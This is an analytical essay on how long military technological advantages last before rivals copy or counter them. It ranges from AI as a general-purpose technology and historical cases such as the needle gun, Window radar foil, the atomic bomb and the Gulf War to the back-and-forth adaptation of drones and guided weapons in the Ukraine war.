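*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and considers it misleading to compare AI to a single weapon or algorithm. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has many different uses, and needs changes in other technologies to deliver most of its benefits. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military effects to arrive late and to be broad, including higher industrial output.

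The delay arises because organisations have to change how they work to suit the new technology. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, but much more once each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the work. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

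Military radio took a similar path. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900. But the Royal Navy's global network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radios until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their ships, the kind of resistance adoption-capacity theory predicts.

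At first, people also misjudged what electricity would be good for. Magazine writers around 1900 predicted rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer and inventor who championed electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A leader with a general-purpose breakthrough may therefore lose part of its head start looking for the best use.

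Ding and Dafoe also argue that these technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian industry. They compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained specialists and, in 1904, became the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But Russia had few electrical engineers and relied on foreign companies for critical parts, which it could not replace when war cut off imports.

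At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their messages. The Germans captured 100,000 men.

To check whether Russia was backward in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have a much narrower range of uses than electricity. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as foreign designs. This suggests that Russia struggled with electricity because it lacked a broad industry. The comparison is imperfect because submarines ran partly on electricity and the Russian ones suffered from the country's reliance on German engines. Ding and Dafoe also caution against generalising from a single case.

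In "Engines of Power", Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe disagree with Michael Horowitz about whether commercial technology narrows the gap between strong and weak militaries. Horowitz argues that it does, because civilian firms spread the technology around the world. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo does not electrify an army, and that countries with a strong civilian industry will pull ahead. Both views can be right, since a weak military might quickly obtain a good image-recognition program and still fall behind across the hundreds of other tasks where AI could help.

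Ding and Dafoe date the start of modern AI to the early 2010s and estimate that, if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that countries may now adopt new technologies faster. Their estimate is also for the transformation of whole armed forces, and a country can win a battle long before that is complete. Germany exploited Russian radio messages at Tannenberg 24 years before it had fully equipped its own air force with radio. But Tannenberg was not decisive in the sense used here, because Russia fought on for three more years.

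A general-purpose technology could also decide a war through production. The share of American factory power from electric motors rose from under 5% in 1899 to 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Electricity was only one cause of that increase, alongside government spending and the mobilisation of industry. But if AI raises output in the same way, a technical lead in AI might win a war of attrition, and both sides of the dispute would be partly right.

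### An algorithm, a drone and a command system

The four accounts lead to different expectations for different kinds of breakthrough. The predictions in this table follow from each writer's reasoning, but no writer made all three.

| Account | New algorithm | New drone | New integrated command system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Fast if it has commercial uses, slower if only armed forces need it | Fast if cheap and made from commercial parts, slower where pilots resist | Slow, because it has few civilian counterparts and disrupts careers |
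| Gilli and Gilli | Fast by itself, slow as part of a complex weapon | Fast for simple models, years or decades for advanced ones | Slow even with stolen designs |
| Ding and Dafoe | Little effect alone, more when combined with many others | Earlier effect, as with submarines | Slow for everyone, quicker with a broad base of AI engineers |
| Dotterrer | Weeks or months | Fast for the software, slower for onboard computing | Fast for the underlying model, slow for integration |

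If an algorithm that finds vehicles in drone video builds on public research, rivals can soon match it, so the leader must install it almost at once to gain anything. That may be possible. Horowitz notes that Project Maven, an American programme to automate the analysis of drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status group and did not change how the armed services operate. With such quick adoption, the leader's advantage could last a few weeks or months, or longer if the method stayed secret.

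How fast a drone spreads depends mainly on its complexity. A rival that captures a cheap model made from commercial parts can study it and buy the same parts, so any lasting advantage would have to come from producing more of them. An advanced drone is closer to a modern fighter. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli applied their argument about tacit knowledge to such aircraft and doubted that China had caught up with the United States. The leader in advanced drones could keep its lead for years, but it would also need years to build a fleet, and better air defences might end its advantage before anyone copied the aircraft.

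An integrated command system would combine data from many sensors, propose plans and coordinate units across a whole force. All four accounts suggest that rivals would take longest to copy this kind of system, but also that the leader would take longest to field it, because the leader would have to connect old equipment, retrain staff and change who makes decisions. If the leader needs eight years and the rival ten, the leader must work on the system for eight years before it gains anything, and its lead then lasts two years.

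A leader could do better by combining a technology that spreads slowly with one that spreads quickly. Suppose it has already spent those eight years and then discovers a much better planning algorithm, which it installs in one month. The rival also understands the algorithm after one month, but it has no comparable command system and needs three years to build one. The leader then has a 36-month window, even though the idea spread almost immediately.

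Most of that advantage would come from the earlier work on the command system. The rival might not have noticed that work in time because, as Horowitz points out, progress in AI is harder to observe than an aircraft carrier being built. The rival's quickest response would probably be to jam or destroy the communications the system depends on, and none of the four theories includes an estimate of how long that would take.

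## Six historical breakthroughs and how long they lasted

Theories of diffusion explain why rivals copy some weapons faster than others, but they give few dates for when countermeasures appeared. Past wars provide some. *Cavalry to Computer*, a survey of seven centuries of military change published in The National Interest, argues that leads in new ways of fighting have become short but are "real and often decisive in war". Since Napoleon's time, a country that got a new technology first has had to exploit it before its main rivals copied or offset the advantage. Rivals usually respond fairly quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough.

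| Breakthrough | In use in quantity | First serious copy or countermeasure | Gain in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian breech-loading rifle | Standard infantry weapon by 1866 | French and Austrian breech-loaders, 1866–67 | Defeat of Austria in about six weeks, never reversed |
| HMS Dreadnought | Four British ships by June 1909 | Four German ships by May 1910 | No war, so no military result |
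| British tanks at Cambrai | 20 November 1917 | German counter-attack, 30 November | Up to 8 km of ground, mostly lost by 7 December |
| "Window" radar-jamming foil | 24 July 1943 | New night-fighter tactics within a month | Destruction of much of Hamburg; the war went on for 21 months |
| US atomic bomb | 6 August 1945 | Soviet test, 29 August 1949 | Japan's surrender, but few concessions from Moscow |
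| Stealth and precision weapons | 17 January 1991 | Serbia shot down a stealth aircraft, March 1999 | Liberation of Kuwait in six weeks, never reversed |

### Three leads that ran out too soon

HMS Dreadnought, with the firepower of two or three older battleships and turbines that made it faster than any of them, joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed Germany's naval expansion, was alarmed by the years from 1906 to 1910, when his own programme began to offset the British advantage. But for most of that time Britain had very few such ships. It had four dreadnought battleships by June 1909, and Germany had four by the end of May 1910. Counted in squadrons rather than single ships, the British window was about one year. (Britain also had three battlecruisers with similar guns and thinner armour, which would widen it somewhat.)

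Britain had no war to fight that year. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the Dreadnought through, had suggested to King Edward VII that the navy sink the German fleet in harbour before it grew, and the King thought he was mad. Britain had lost its technical lead years before war came in 1914. It still outnumbered Germany in dreadnoughts by roughly three to two, thanks to its shipyards and budget.

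British tanks attacked at Cambrai on 20 November 1917. They crushed barbed wire, crossed trenches on bundles of brushwood and sheltered the infantry behind them. According to The National Interest, nearly 500 tanks broke the German lines on a 12-kilometre front within hours, which surprised the senior British commanders as much as anyone. Cavalry was waiting to ride through the gap, so its claim that the commanders had made no plans to exploit such a fast breakthrough is slightly too strong. But the cavalry could not get far against the remaining machine guns, and the tanks could not go on without the cavalry. By nightfall 179 tanks were out of action, 65 of them stopped by German fire and the rest broken down or stuck.

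Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked, and by 7 December they had recovered most of the lost ground without an equivalent tank. Their infantry went round strongpoints and attacked behind a short, heavy bombardment, against a British force that had lost the element of surprise and many of its tanks. Tanks still gave the British an advantage when the opportunity ended, but they could not stay in action for long. They had the same weakness the next summer at Amiens, where the British began with more than 400 fighting tanks and had six fit for action on the fifth day.

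The bombing of Hamburg gives the clearest measurement of a short lead, because Royal Air Force (RAF) Bomber Command counted its aircraft every morning. German radar operators guided each night fighter to a bomber and aimed many of the anti-aircraft guns. Their main sets worked at a wavelength of about 54 centimetres. A strip of foil half that length reflects such a signal strongly, so a few bundles of slowly falling strips looked like a stream of bombers on the screen. The RAF codenamed the foil Window and first dropped it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943.

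Bomber Command lost 12 of 791 aircraft that night, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% on earlier raids on the city. The loss rate rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1% on the three later raids of the series, although a thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last. On 23 August, 30 days after it first dropped the foil, Bomber Command attacked Berlin and lost 56 of about 720 aircraft, nearly 8%.

German engineers had not solved the problem by then, so controllers stopped steering each fighter by radar. Instead they broadcast a running account of where the bombers were heading, and pilots looked for them over the target by the light of searchlights and fires. A new airborne radar on a longer wavelength, which the foil did not jam, came into wide use the following winter. Germany did not need to copy the foil because it had already developed the same thing, and each side had held its own back for about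 a year for fear that the other would learn from it.

In the first ten days the RAF killed around 40,000 people and drove about a million out of Hamburg. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, warned Hitler that similar attacks on six more cities would halt arms production. If Speer was right, the exploitation time was the time Bomber Command needed to burn six more cities. Bomber Command had about a month, and in that time it did not inflict comparable destruction on another city. Within five months, Hamburg was producing at about 80% of its earlier level.

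### Prussia's rifle in 1866

The war between Prussia and Austria is a much stronger candidate for a war won by a single breakthrough. Prussia had adopted Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse's "needle gun" in 1841. A soldier loaded it by opening the rear of the barrel, inserting a paper cartridge that held powder, primer and bullet, and closing the bolt. The trigger drove a long needle through the powder into the primer. A Prussian could fire four or five shots a minute and reload lying down, while an Austrian with a muzzle-loading rifle fired about two and usually had to stand to ram the bullet down the barrel.

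The Austrian rifle was accurate at longer range, but Austrian commanders had given up that advantage by training their infantry to charge in dense columns with the bayonet after losing to France in 1859. These charges brought the men close to the fastest-firing rifle in Europe.

Fighting began in mid-June 1866. The Austrians won at Trautenau on 27 June but lost about 4,800 men, compared with 1,300 for the Prussians. At Königgrätz on 3 July, Austria and its Saxon ally lost some 44,000 men, roughly half of them as prisoners, while Prussia lost about 9,000. The two sides agreed preliminary peace terms on 26 July. Austria gave up its place in German politics and never regained it, even after its army had breech-loaders of its own. If the rifle produced this outcome, Prussia exploited it in about six weeks and gained a decisive advantage in the strict sense.

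It was probably not the only cause. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, brought his armies to the frontier on five railway lines, while Austria had only one to its assembly area in Moravia. Prussia's alliance with Italy forced Austria to keep a whole army in the south. Planning and marching brought a second Prussian army onto the Austrian flank at Königgrätz in the early afternoon, and its arrival decided the battle.

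France adopted a better breech-loader, the Chassepot, within two months of Königgrätz. It had about twice the range of the needle gun, which Prussia was still using when France declared war in July 1870. The French rifles were effective at Gravelotte, where the Prussians lost about 20,000 men to France's 12,000, but France still lost the war and its emperor. Prussia had superior artillery by then, so the war wasn't a clean test of rifles, but it shows that an army with better staff work, mobilisation and guns could win without the better infantry weapon.

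The rifle probably mattered most in combination with the plan. At Königgrätz, a single Prussian division held a wood through the morning against much of two Austrian corps, which gave the second army time to arrive. The division might well have lost the wood if its men had needed to stand to reload. It's unclear whether Prussia would have lost the war without the rifle, but it would have suffered more casualties and perhaps fought for longer, giving France more time to intervene.

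The case is also weaker evidence for a short lead than its fame suggests. Prussia needed most of two decades to equip its infantry, and its rivals had 25 years to respond. They had seen the rifle in action in 1849 and against Denmark in 1864. Austria considered breech-loaders but kept its old rifle, partly to save money and partly for fear that soldiers would waste ammunition. The 1866 war was short, but a rival that had started converting its rifles after the Danish war might have faced Prussia on much more equal terms.

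In the American Civil War, the Union had the same technology but was slow to field it. The National Interest repeats a Confederate general's remark that the war would have ended within a year if Union infantry had from the start carried even the breech-loaders available in 1861. The Union introduced repeating rifles in large numbers only late in the war, when it was already fighting from trenches and wearing down the Confederacy's weaker economy.

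### Japan's surrender in August 1945

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with one on 6 August, three weeks later. No other weapon in the table went from proof to use so fast. The United States destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on the 15th. Japan had no means of copying the bomb, and its air defences could not reliably stop a lone aircraft at high altitude. The breakthrough easily passes the test, because the window was years long and exploitation took nine days. *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* (Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer) is sceptical about most new weapons but treats this one as the exception, and suggests that truly transformative technologies may be decisive by nature.

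But Japan was already losing before the atomic bombs fell. American submarines had been severely reducing its merchant shipping since 1943, and mines dropped from aircraft reduced it further in the last year of the war, as Howard and Guilmartin recount in *Two Historians in Technology and War* (1994). Japan had gone to war largely because it had no oil at home, so the loss of tankers was crippling. Incendiary raids had burned more than 60 of its cities. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, even without the bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Later historians have found that judgment too confident, since Japan's army was still preparing to fight on the beaches.

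The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August and invaded Manchuria a few hours later. Until then, Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate a milder peace. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that losing this hope influenced the decision to surrender more than the bombs did. Japan's inner war council did not hold a full meeting on surrender until the morning of 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet attack. Sadao Asada gives the bombs more weight, and points out that the emperor told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet declaration, that the new weapon made it impossible to continue the war. The council split evenly even after hearing about Nagasaki, and the emperor broke the tie.

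The two shocks came within three days of each other, so historians cannot cleanly separate their effects. The bomb probably helped decide when Japan surrendered, but blockade, bombing and the loss of its navy had already largely decided that Japan would lose. The effect on timing was still large, since an invasion planned for November could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. But because the United States was already winning, the bomb is weak evidence that a breakthrough can win an evenly matched war.

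The United States also had fewer atomic bombs than it appeared to. After Nagasaki it had no third bomb ready, and expected to be able to drop the next one in the second half of August. Japan's leaders did not know this. The bomb's effect came partly from their fear of further attacks, and a country with a technological lead can't count on that fear if its opponent has good intelligence.

### Why the monopoly did not work on Moscow

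The American nuclear monopoly lasted a little over four years, far longer than any lead during the Second World War. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade. Nuclear weapons may have made Stalin more careful about starting a war, but they didn't make him withdraw from anywhere that mattered to him.

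One reason was the small size of the American arsenal. The United States had two atomic weapons at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. For much of that period, only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied what would happen if every bomb in the current war plan hit its target in some 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but concluded that this would not by itself bring about surrender and that the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe.

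So the fielding time depended on the enemy. Two bombs were enough against Japan, which had no navy, was under blockade and was within easy range. Against the Soviet Union, the United States would have needed hundreds of bombs, a fleet of aircraft and bases to fly them from, and it was only beginning to have these when the first Soviet device exploded on 29 August 1949. F was therefore three weeks for a war against Japan but about four years for one against the Soviet Union, nearly as long as C.

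The Soviet Union also had something close to a countermeasure from the first day, because its army could threaten to overrun American allies in Europe. This could not prevent an atomic attack, but it gave the United States more to lose by launching one. Stalin strengthened his position by refusing to look frightened. Threats of atomic attack were also hard to believe over anything short of war. The United States had just demobilised most of its forces and was not going to destroy Leningrad over the composition of the Polish cabinet, and both governments knew it.

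Washington also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, an estimate that was four years too late. Soviet spies had passed on details of the American design. The National Interest adds that the Soviet Union later built a nuclear force that rivaled the American one, even though its economy was much smaller and a German invasion had destroyed many of its most productive areas. A country that doesn't know when its lead will end can't confidently plan to use the last year of it.

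### The Iraqi army in 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. The American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped fighting four days later, after freeing Kuwait. Stealth aircraft, whose shape and coatings weaken radar echoes, struck Baghdad from the first night. In the popular account, the coalition won because of these aircraft, laser-guided bombs, thermal sights and satellite navigation.

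Some of the technology used in the Gulf War was not new. The F-117 stealth aircraft had been in service since 1983. American aircraft had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on South-East Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf War according to The National Interest, yet the United States did not win in Vietnam.

Iraq also had some means of responding to stealth aircraft. Its 58 batteries of surface-to-air missiles provided only thin cover, and most of its radars could not detect stealth aircraft. But its Soviet-made P-12 and P-18 radars and six Chinese sets could detect them to a limited extent, according to From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*. The Serbian crew that shot down an F-117 in March 1999 used a P-18 and an SA-3 missile battery, both types that Iraq had owned in 1991. Part of the countermeasure to stealth was therefore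 more skilful use of old equipment by the Serbs, who had practised for years and moved it constantly.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) built a general argument on this kind of difference. Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, wanted to explain the coalition's low losses rather than its victory, which most people had expected. The enemy killed only 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops. That was fewer than one in 3,000, and less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its 1967 victory. The closest published forecast of coalition deaths had been too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

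In his view, bombing alone could not explain the lopsided result, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign and the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back. Better tanks could not explain it either. The US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks with no thermal sights, and lost fewer of them than the US Army lost of its modern tanks. Iraqi incompetence was not enough, since earlier armies had fought as badly without such lopsided results.

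Biddle argued that new technology multiplies the damage done by mistakes. Republican Guard crews heaped sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand made the tanks visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop shells. Their outposts failed to report the American advance. After weeks of air attack, many crews habitually left their vehicles for shelters when they heard explosions. On 26 February, three American cavalry troops attacked a Guard brigade in a sandstorm at a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire.

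The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses had recorded this battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. Biddle compared simulations in which the programmers corrected Iraqi mistakes, took away American equipment or made the American advance clumsier.

| Change from the real battle | Iraqi mistakes remaining | US vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
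| Iraqis well dug in and warned | None | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis well dug in | No warning | 5 |
| Iraqis warned | Poor positions | About 2 |
| No US thermal sights; Iraqis warned | Poor positions | 39 |
| No US thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No US thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| US force arrives strung out | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

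With all its technology, the American force loses over 70% of its vehicles to a defender who makes neither mistake. If the defender makes just one of them, the attack succeeds with almost no losses. Without the Americans' thermal sights, the defender can survive that same mistake. Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between two skilled armies.

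Other analysts objected, and Biddle (1997) summarized and responded to their arguments in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press held that either skill or technology would have produced a rout without the other. He cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al-Batin, where the newest American tanks withstood close-range fire from Iraqi tanks. Biddle replied that defending is easier than attacking, so Burqan is weak evidence about assaults on prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, he noted, at least 76 Iraqi tanks together scored between four and 11 hits and knocked out four of the supposedly invulnerable American tanks.

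Press and Biddle also asked different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was one-sided, and Biddle why the coalition's losses were unprecedentedly low. Press's question matters more for the breakthrough argument. If the coalition would have won with 1970s equipment and Israeli-style losses, its technology saved thousands of lives without changing the result. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, still held that soldiers mattered more than bombers. He called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory and credited the training and equipment of American and British ground troops, along with Iraq's bad timing.

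Thomas Keaney gave air technology the main role. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was, and complained that Biddle had built a theory of war on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle replied that the simulations filled only about eight of the article's 40 pages. That is fair, but the most striking numbers come from those pages. The software also gave the simulated Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the errors the programmers put in. The run with almost 50 losses therefore describes Americans in Iraqi tanks rather than the real Iraqi army dug in more deeply. That result is consistent with real exercises in California's Mojave Desert, where a highly practised opposing force with Soviet-type equipment regularly beat visiting American units.

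The debate over whether machines or people deserve the credit was never settled. The Dupuy Institute describes a camp on each side, both sure that the Gulf War proved them right. Rochlin and Demchak report critics' warning that, after the first few days, much of the war was more like a structured training exercise than a fight. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writers mostly drew lessons about technology and joint operations and overlooked the gap in skill between the two sides.

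In his rebuttal, Biddle suspected that the Iraqis would have fared much the same if they had owned American equipment and used it as badly. On that view, Iraq could have copied every weapon in the coalition's arsenal and still not have caught up, because it also needed warning drills, deeply dug positions and accurate gunners. Iraq had more than five months to prepare between invading Kuwait and the first air raid, but it spent them piling up sand instead of digging in.

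### How far six famous cases can be trusted

The military historian Michael Howard warned officers in 1994 that the words "all history teaches" usually introduce "bad history and worse logic". The same criticism could apply to conclusions drawn from these six cases. They are famous because something dramatic happened, or nearly did, while promising weapons that reached the front and made no difference tend to be forgotten.

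Histories can overstate how often military breakthroughs decide wars if historians are more likely to write about the decisive ones. Suppose, for illustration, that armies have fielded 100 real breakthroughs and that five decided a war. If historians write about all five and about five of the other 95, half the breakthroughs they cover were decisive, when the true rate is one in 20. Hundley writes in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* that technology-driven revolutions in military affairs give an advantage to the first nation to use them. He may well be right, but a new weapon is called a revolution only if it works, so a study of revolutions leaves out most of the failures.

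Poison gas could easily be added as a seventh case. In April 1915, German chlorine opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line near Ypres. The Germans had too few reserves nearby to advance through it, and Allied troops had crude masks within days. Ten years later, the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart was right about aircraft, tanks and submarines but, as Regens and colleagues point out, still overestimated what gas would do.

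In their own survey of wars since 1914, they find that new weapons have mostly disrupted the way armies fight without transforming it. They cite Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, which was devastating at first but ended in German defeat. The survey is a useful check on enthusiasm, but it addresses a broader question than this one, since a weapon could win a single war without changing warfare in general very much.

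Besides the problem of choosing cases by outcome, the weapons arrived alongside other changes, so their effects are hard to separate. At Cambrai the British artillery opened fire without the usual ranging shots, which preserved surprise and might have gained ground without any tanks. In 1940 the British and French had armoured forces about equal to Germany's in size and quality, as well as modern aircraft and radios. Germany conquered France in six weeks because it had worked out how to use the same equipment better. The National Interest counts this among the clearest cases of a brief, decisive lead, but the lead was hardly technological. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States caught up within a few years, but France was defeated before it could.

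Howard and Guilmartin give the opposite example, a good weapon without the industry to support it. German light anti-tank guns that fired shot with a tungsten carbide core were among the most powerful of the war, but Germany had no tungsten deposits and dropped the guns in 1942. They conclude that none of the war's key technologies makes sense apart from the others, or from the factories and supply lines behind them. Rossiter and Layton likewise find it hard to isolate one technology as the cause of a military revolution.

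In the same war of 1866, the side with better technology lost a battle at sea. On 20 July, 17 days after Königgrätz, an Austrian fleet met a larger and more modern Italian one, with more ironclads and better guns, off the island of Lissa. The Austrian admiral, Wilhelm von Tegetthoff, had drilled his crews and told them to ram, and he sank two Italian ironclads without losing a ship. Historians could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much technology mattered in the war, depending on whether they knew only about the rifles or only about the ships.

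## How long advantages have lasted in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 provides a more detailed record than the six famous cases. Both armies have repeatedly introduced new weapons, and officials or researchers have sometimes measured how well a weapon worked before and after the other side responded.

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides were developing new drones and defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The larger advantages in this table lasted from a few weeks to most of a year.

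| Advantage | In use in quantity | Copied or blunted | Approximate time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur guided shells (Ukraine) | 2022 | Hit rate down to 6% by August 2023 | One year |
| JDAM guided bombs (Ukraine) | February 2023 | Jammed within weeks; improved in May, jammed again by July | Weeks, then two months |
| Fibre-optic drones (Russia) | August 2024 | Ukrainian copies from mid-2025, but no reliable countermeasure | Ten months or more |
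| Interceptor drones (Ukraine) | March to May 2026 | Russian jet drones in June and July 2026 | Two to four months |
| Jet-powered drones (Russia) | July 2026 | Ukraine stopping about three-quarters by November 2026 | Four months, still incomplete |

### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

The American Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that steers by signals from GPS satellites. Those signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer can drown them out or broadcast false time signals, so the shell miscalculates its position and drifts off course, as Kyiv Post explains.

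Ukrainian gunners found the shells very accurate when they first fired them in 2022. Ukrainian military researchers compiled results from nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from a peak of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, and the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

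The last figures are uncertain. By then crews were firing far fewer Excaliburs, and nobody saw where many of them landed, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal. Crews also disliked the shells because they required time-consuming calculations and programming. But missing observations are unlikely to explain a fall from one hit in two to about one in 17. The fall also came at a bad time for Ukraine, which had launched its main offensive of the year in June.

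Guided bombs lost their advantage faster. Ukrainian aircraft surprised the Russians in February 2023 when they began dropping JDAMs, ordinary bombs with an added guidance kit. Within weeks, jamming was making the bombs miss by between 20 metres and more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers delivered an improved version in May, but Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. It was still above 60% for much of the year, so the bombs remained useful.

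Some weapons remained more effective. Nearly 90% of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine first received in November 2023 hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow missile also compares the ground below it with an internal map, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming. Ukrainian officials still expected whatever was working in 2024 to lose its effect within a year.

Guided weapons probably helped to move the front in 2022. HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher, fired GPS-guided rockets at ammunition depots and command posts behind Russian lines, and at the bridges that supplied Russian troops in the city of Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city that November. Months of ground attacks also contributed, as did the river Dnipro, which left the Russians dependent on a few crossings. Russian jamming later made the rockets miss by 15 metres or more, enough for one aimed at a pontoon bridge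 to land in the water, but by then Ukraine had regained the city.

### Radio-controlled attack drones

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft that carries explosives, and its pilot steers by watching video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses, so the video breaks up or the pilot's commands don't arrive. The drone's maker can switch to another frequency, and the enemy then needs a jammer that covers it. Both changes are cheap, which helps explain how a cycle of change and response can take as little as two weeks.

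Ukraine turned to drones early in the war because Russia had larger forces, and Russia then did the same. Kirichenko (2025), writing in the US Army War College's online journal, reports that FPV strikes without AI guidance hit their targets only 30–50% of the time, yet he attributes 70–80% of battlefield casualties to drones. Jamming stopped many of the drones, and both armies responded by making more.

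Ukraine has rapidly expanded its drone production. *Ghost in the Machine* cites a 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine built about 2.2 million in 2024 and expected to build more than 4.5 million in 2025, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine set aside around €30 billion for 2026 to buy nine million drones.

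Ukraine's defence ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits on Russian targets in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets with drones* (2026). Russia has copied Ukraine's organisation as well as its equipment. Forces News (2026) reports Ukrainian intelligence estimates that Russia's separate drone force had 80,000 soldiers at the start of the year and planned to expand to 165,000.

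This part of the war looks much like the attrition essay's forecast. Each side knows how the other's FPV drones work, neither has found a defence that stops most of them for long, and much of the contest is over who can supply more drones and pilots.

### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone trails a cable thinner than fishing line that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so it has no radio link to jam. Russia first used these drones at scale in August 2024, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). In early 2025, pilots flew them from about 20 kilometres away, and CEPA later reported Russian models with ranges of up to 50 kilometres.

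Ukraine could see at once how Russia's fibre-optic drones worked, since their cables lay across the fields, but copying them still took most of a year. In August 2025 Ukraine was "scrambling to catch up", according to Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), while Russia benefited from its close relations with China, the leading maker of optical fibre. Sutea dates the Ukrainian surge to the middle of that year and says the authorities approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs within months. Front-line commanders interviewed for CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* thought Russia was still ahead.

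The idea had therefore spread almost immediately, and the delay came from building the drones in large numbers. Dotterrer's estimate of weeks or months for an AI technique would have been far too short for these drones, even though they were less complex than a stealth fighter.

Copying also helped Ukraine less than a countermeasure would have. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones can destroy Russian trucks, but they don't protect Ukrainian trucks from Russian drones. Soldiers were trying shotguns, physical barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors, but in February 2026 Sutea still considered none of them dependable. Ukraine's copies made the contest more equal but left both armies' supply lines exposed.

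### The loss of the Kursk foothold

Ukrainian troops crossed the border in August 2024 and seized part of Russia's Kursk region around the town of Sudzha. They depended on one supply route, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy, and Russian forces used fibre-optic drones to hunt the vehicles on it. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio that Sutea calls unprecedented. He quotes a Ukrainian medic who said the drones covered every route and nobody could deliver ammunition or provisions.

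On 25 February 2025 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon began a wave of attacks on the road, according to *Advanced drone tactics drove Ukrainian troops out of Kursk* (2025), a reposted Forbes article. Ukraine's defences north and east of Sudzha collapsed on 8–9 March, and its troops pulled out over the following days. If Rubicon's campaign caused the withdrawal, Russia used its lead to regain territory in about two weeks, before Ukraine had a comparable drone fleet.

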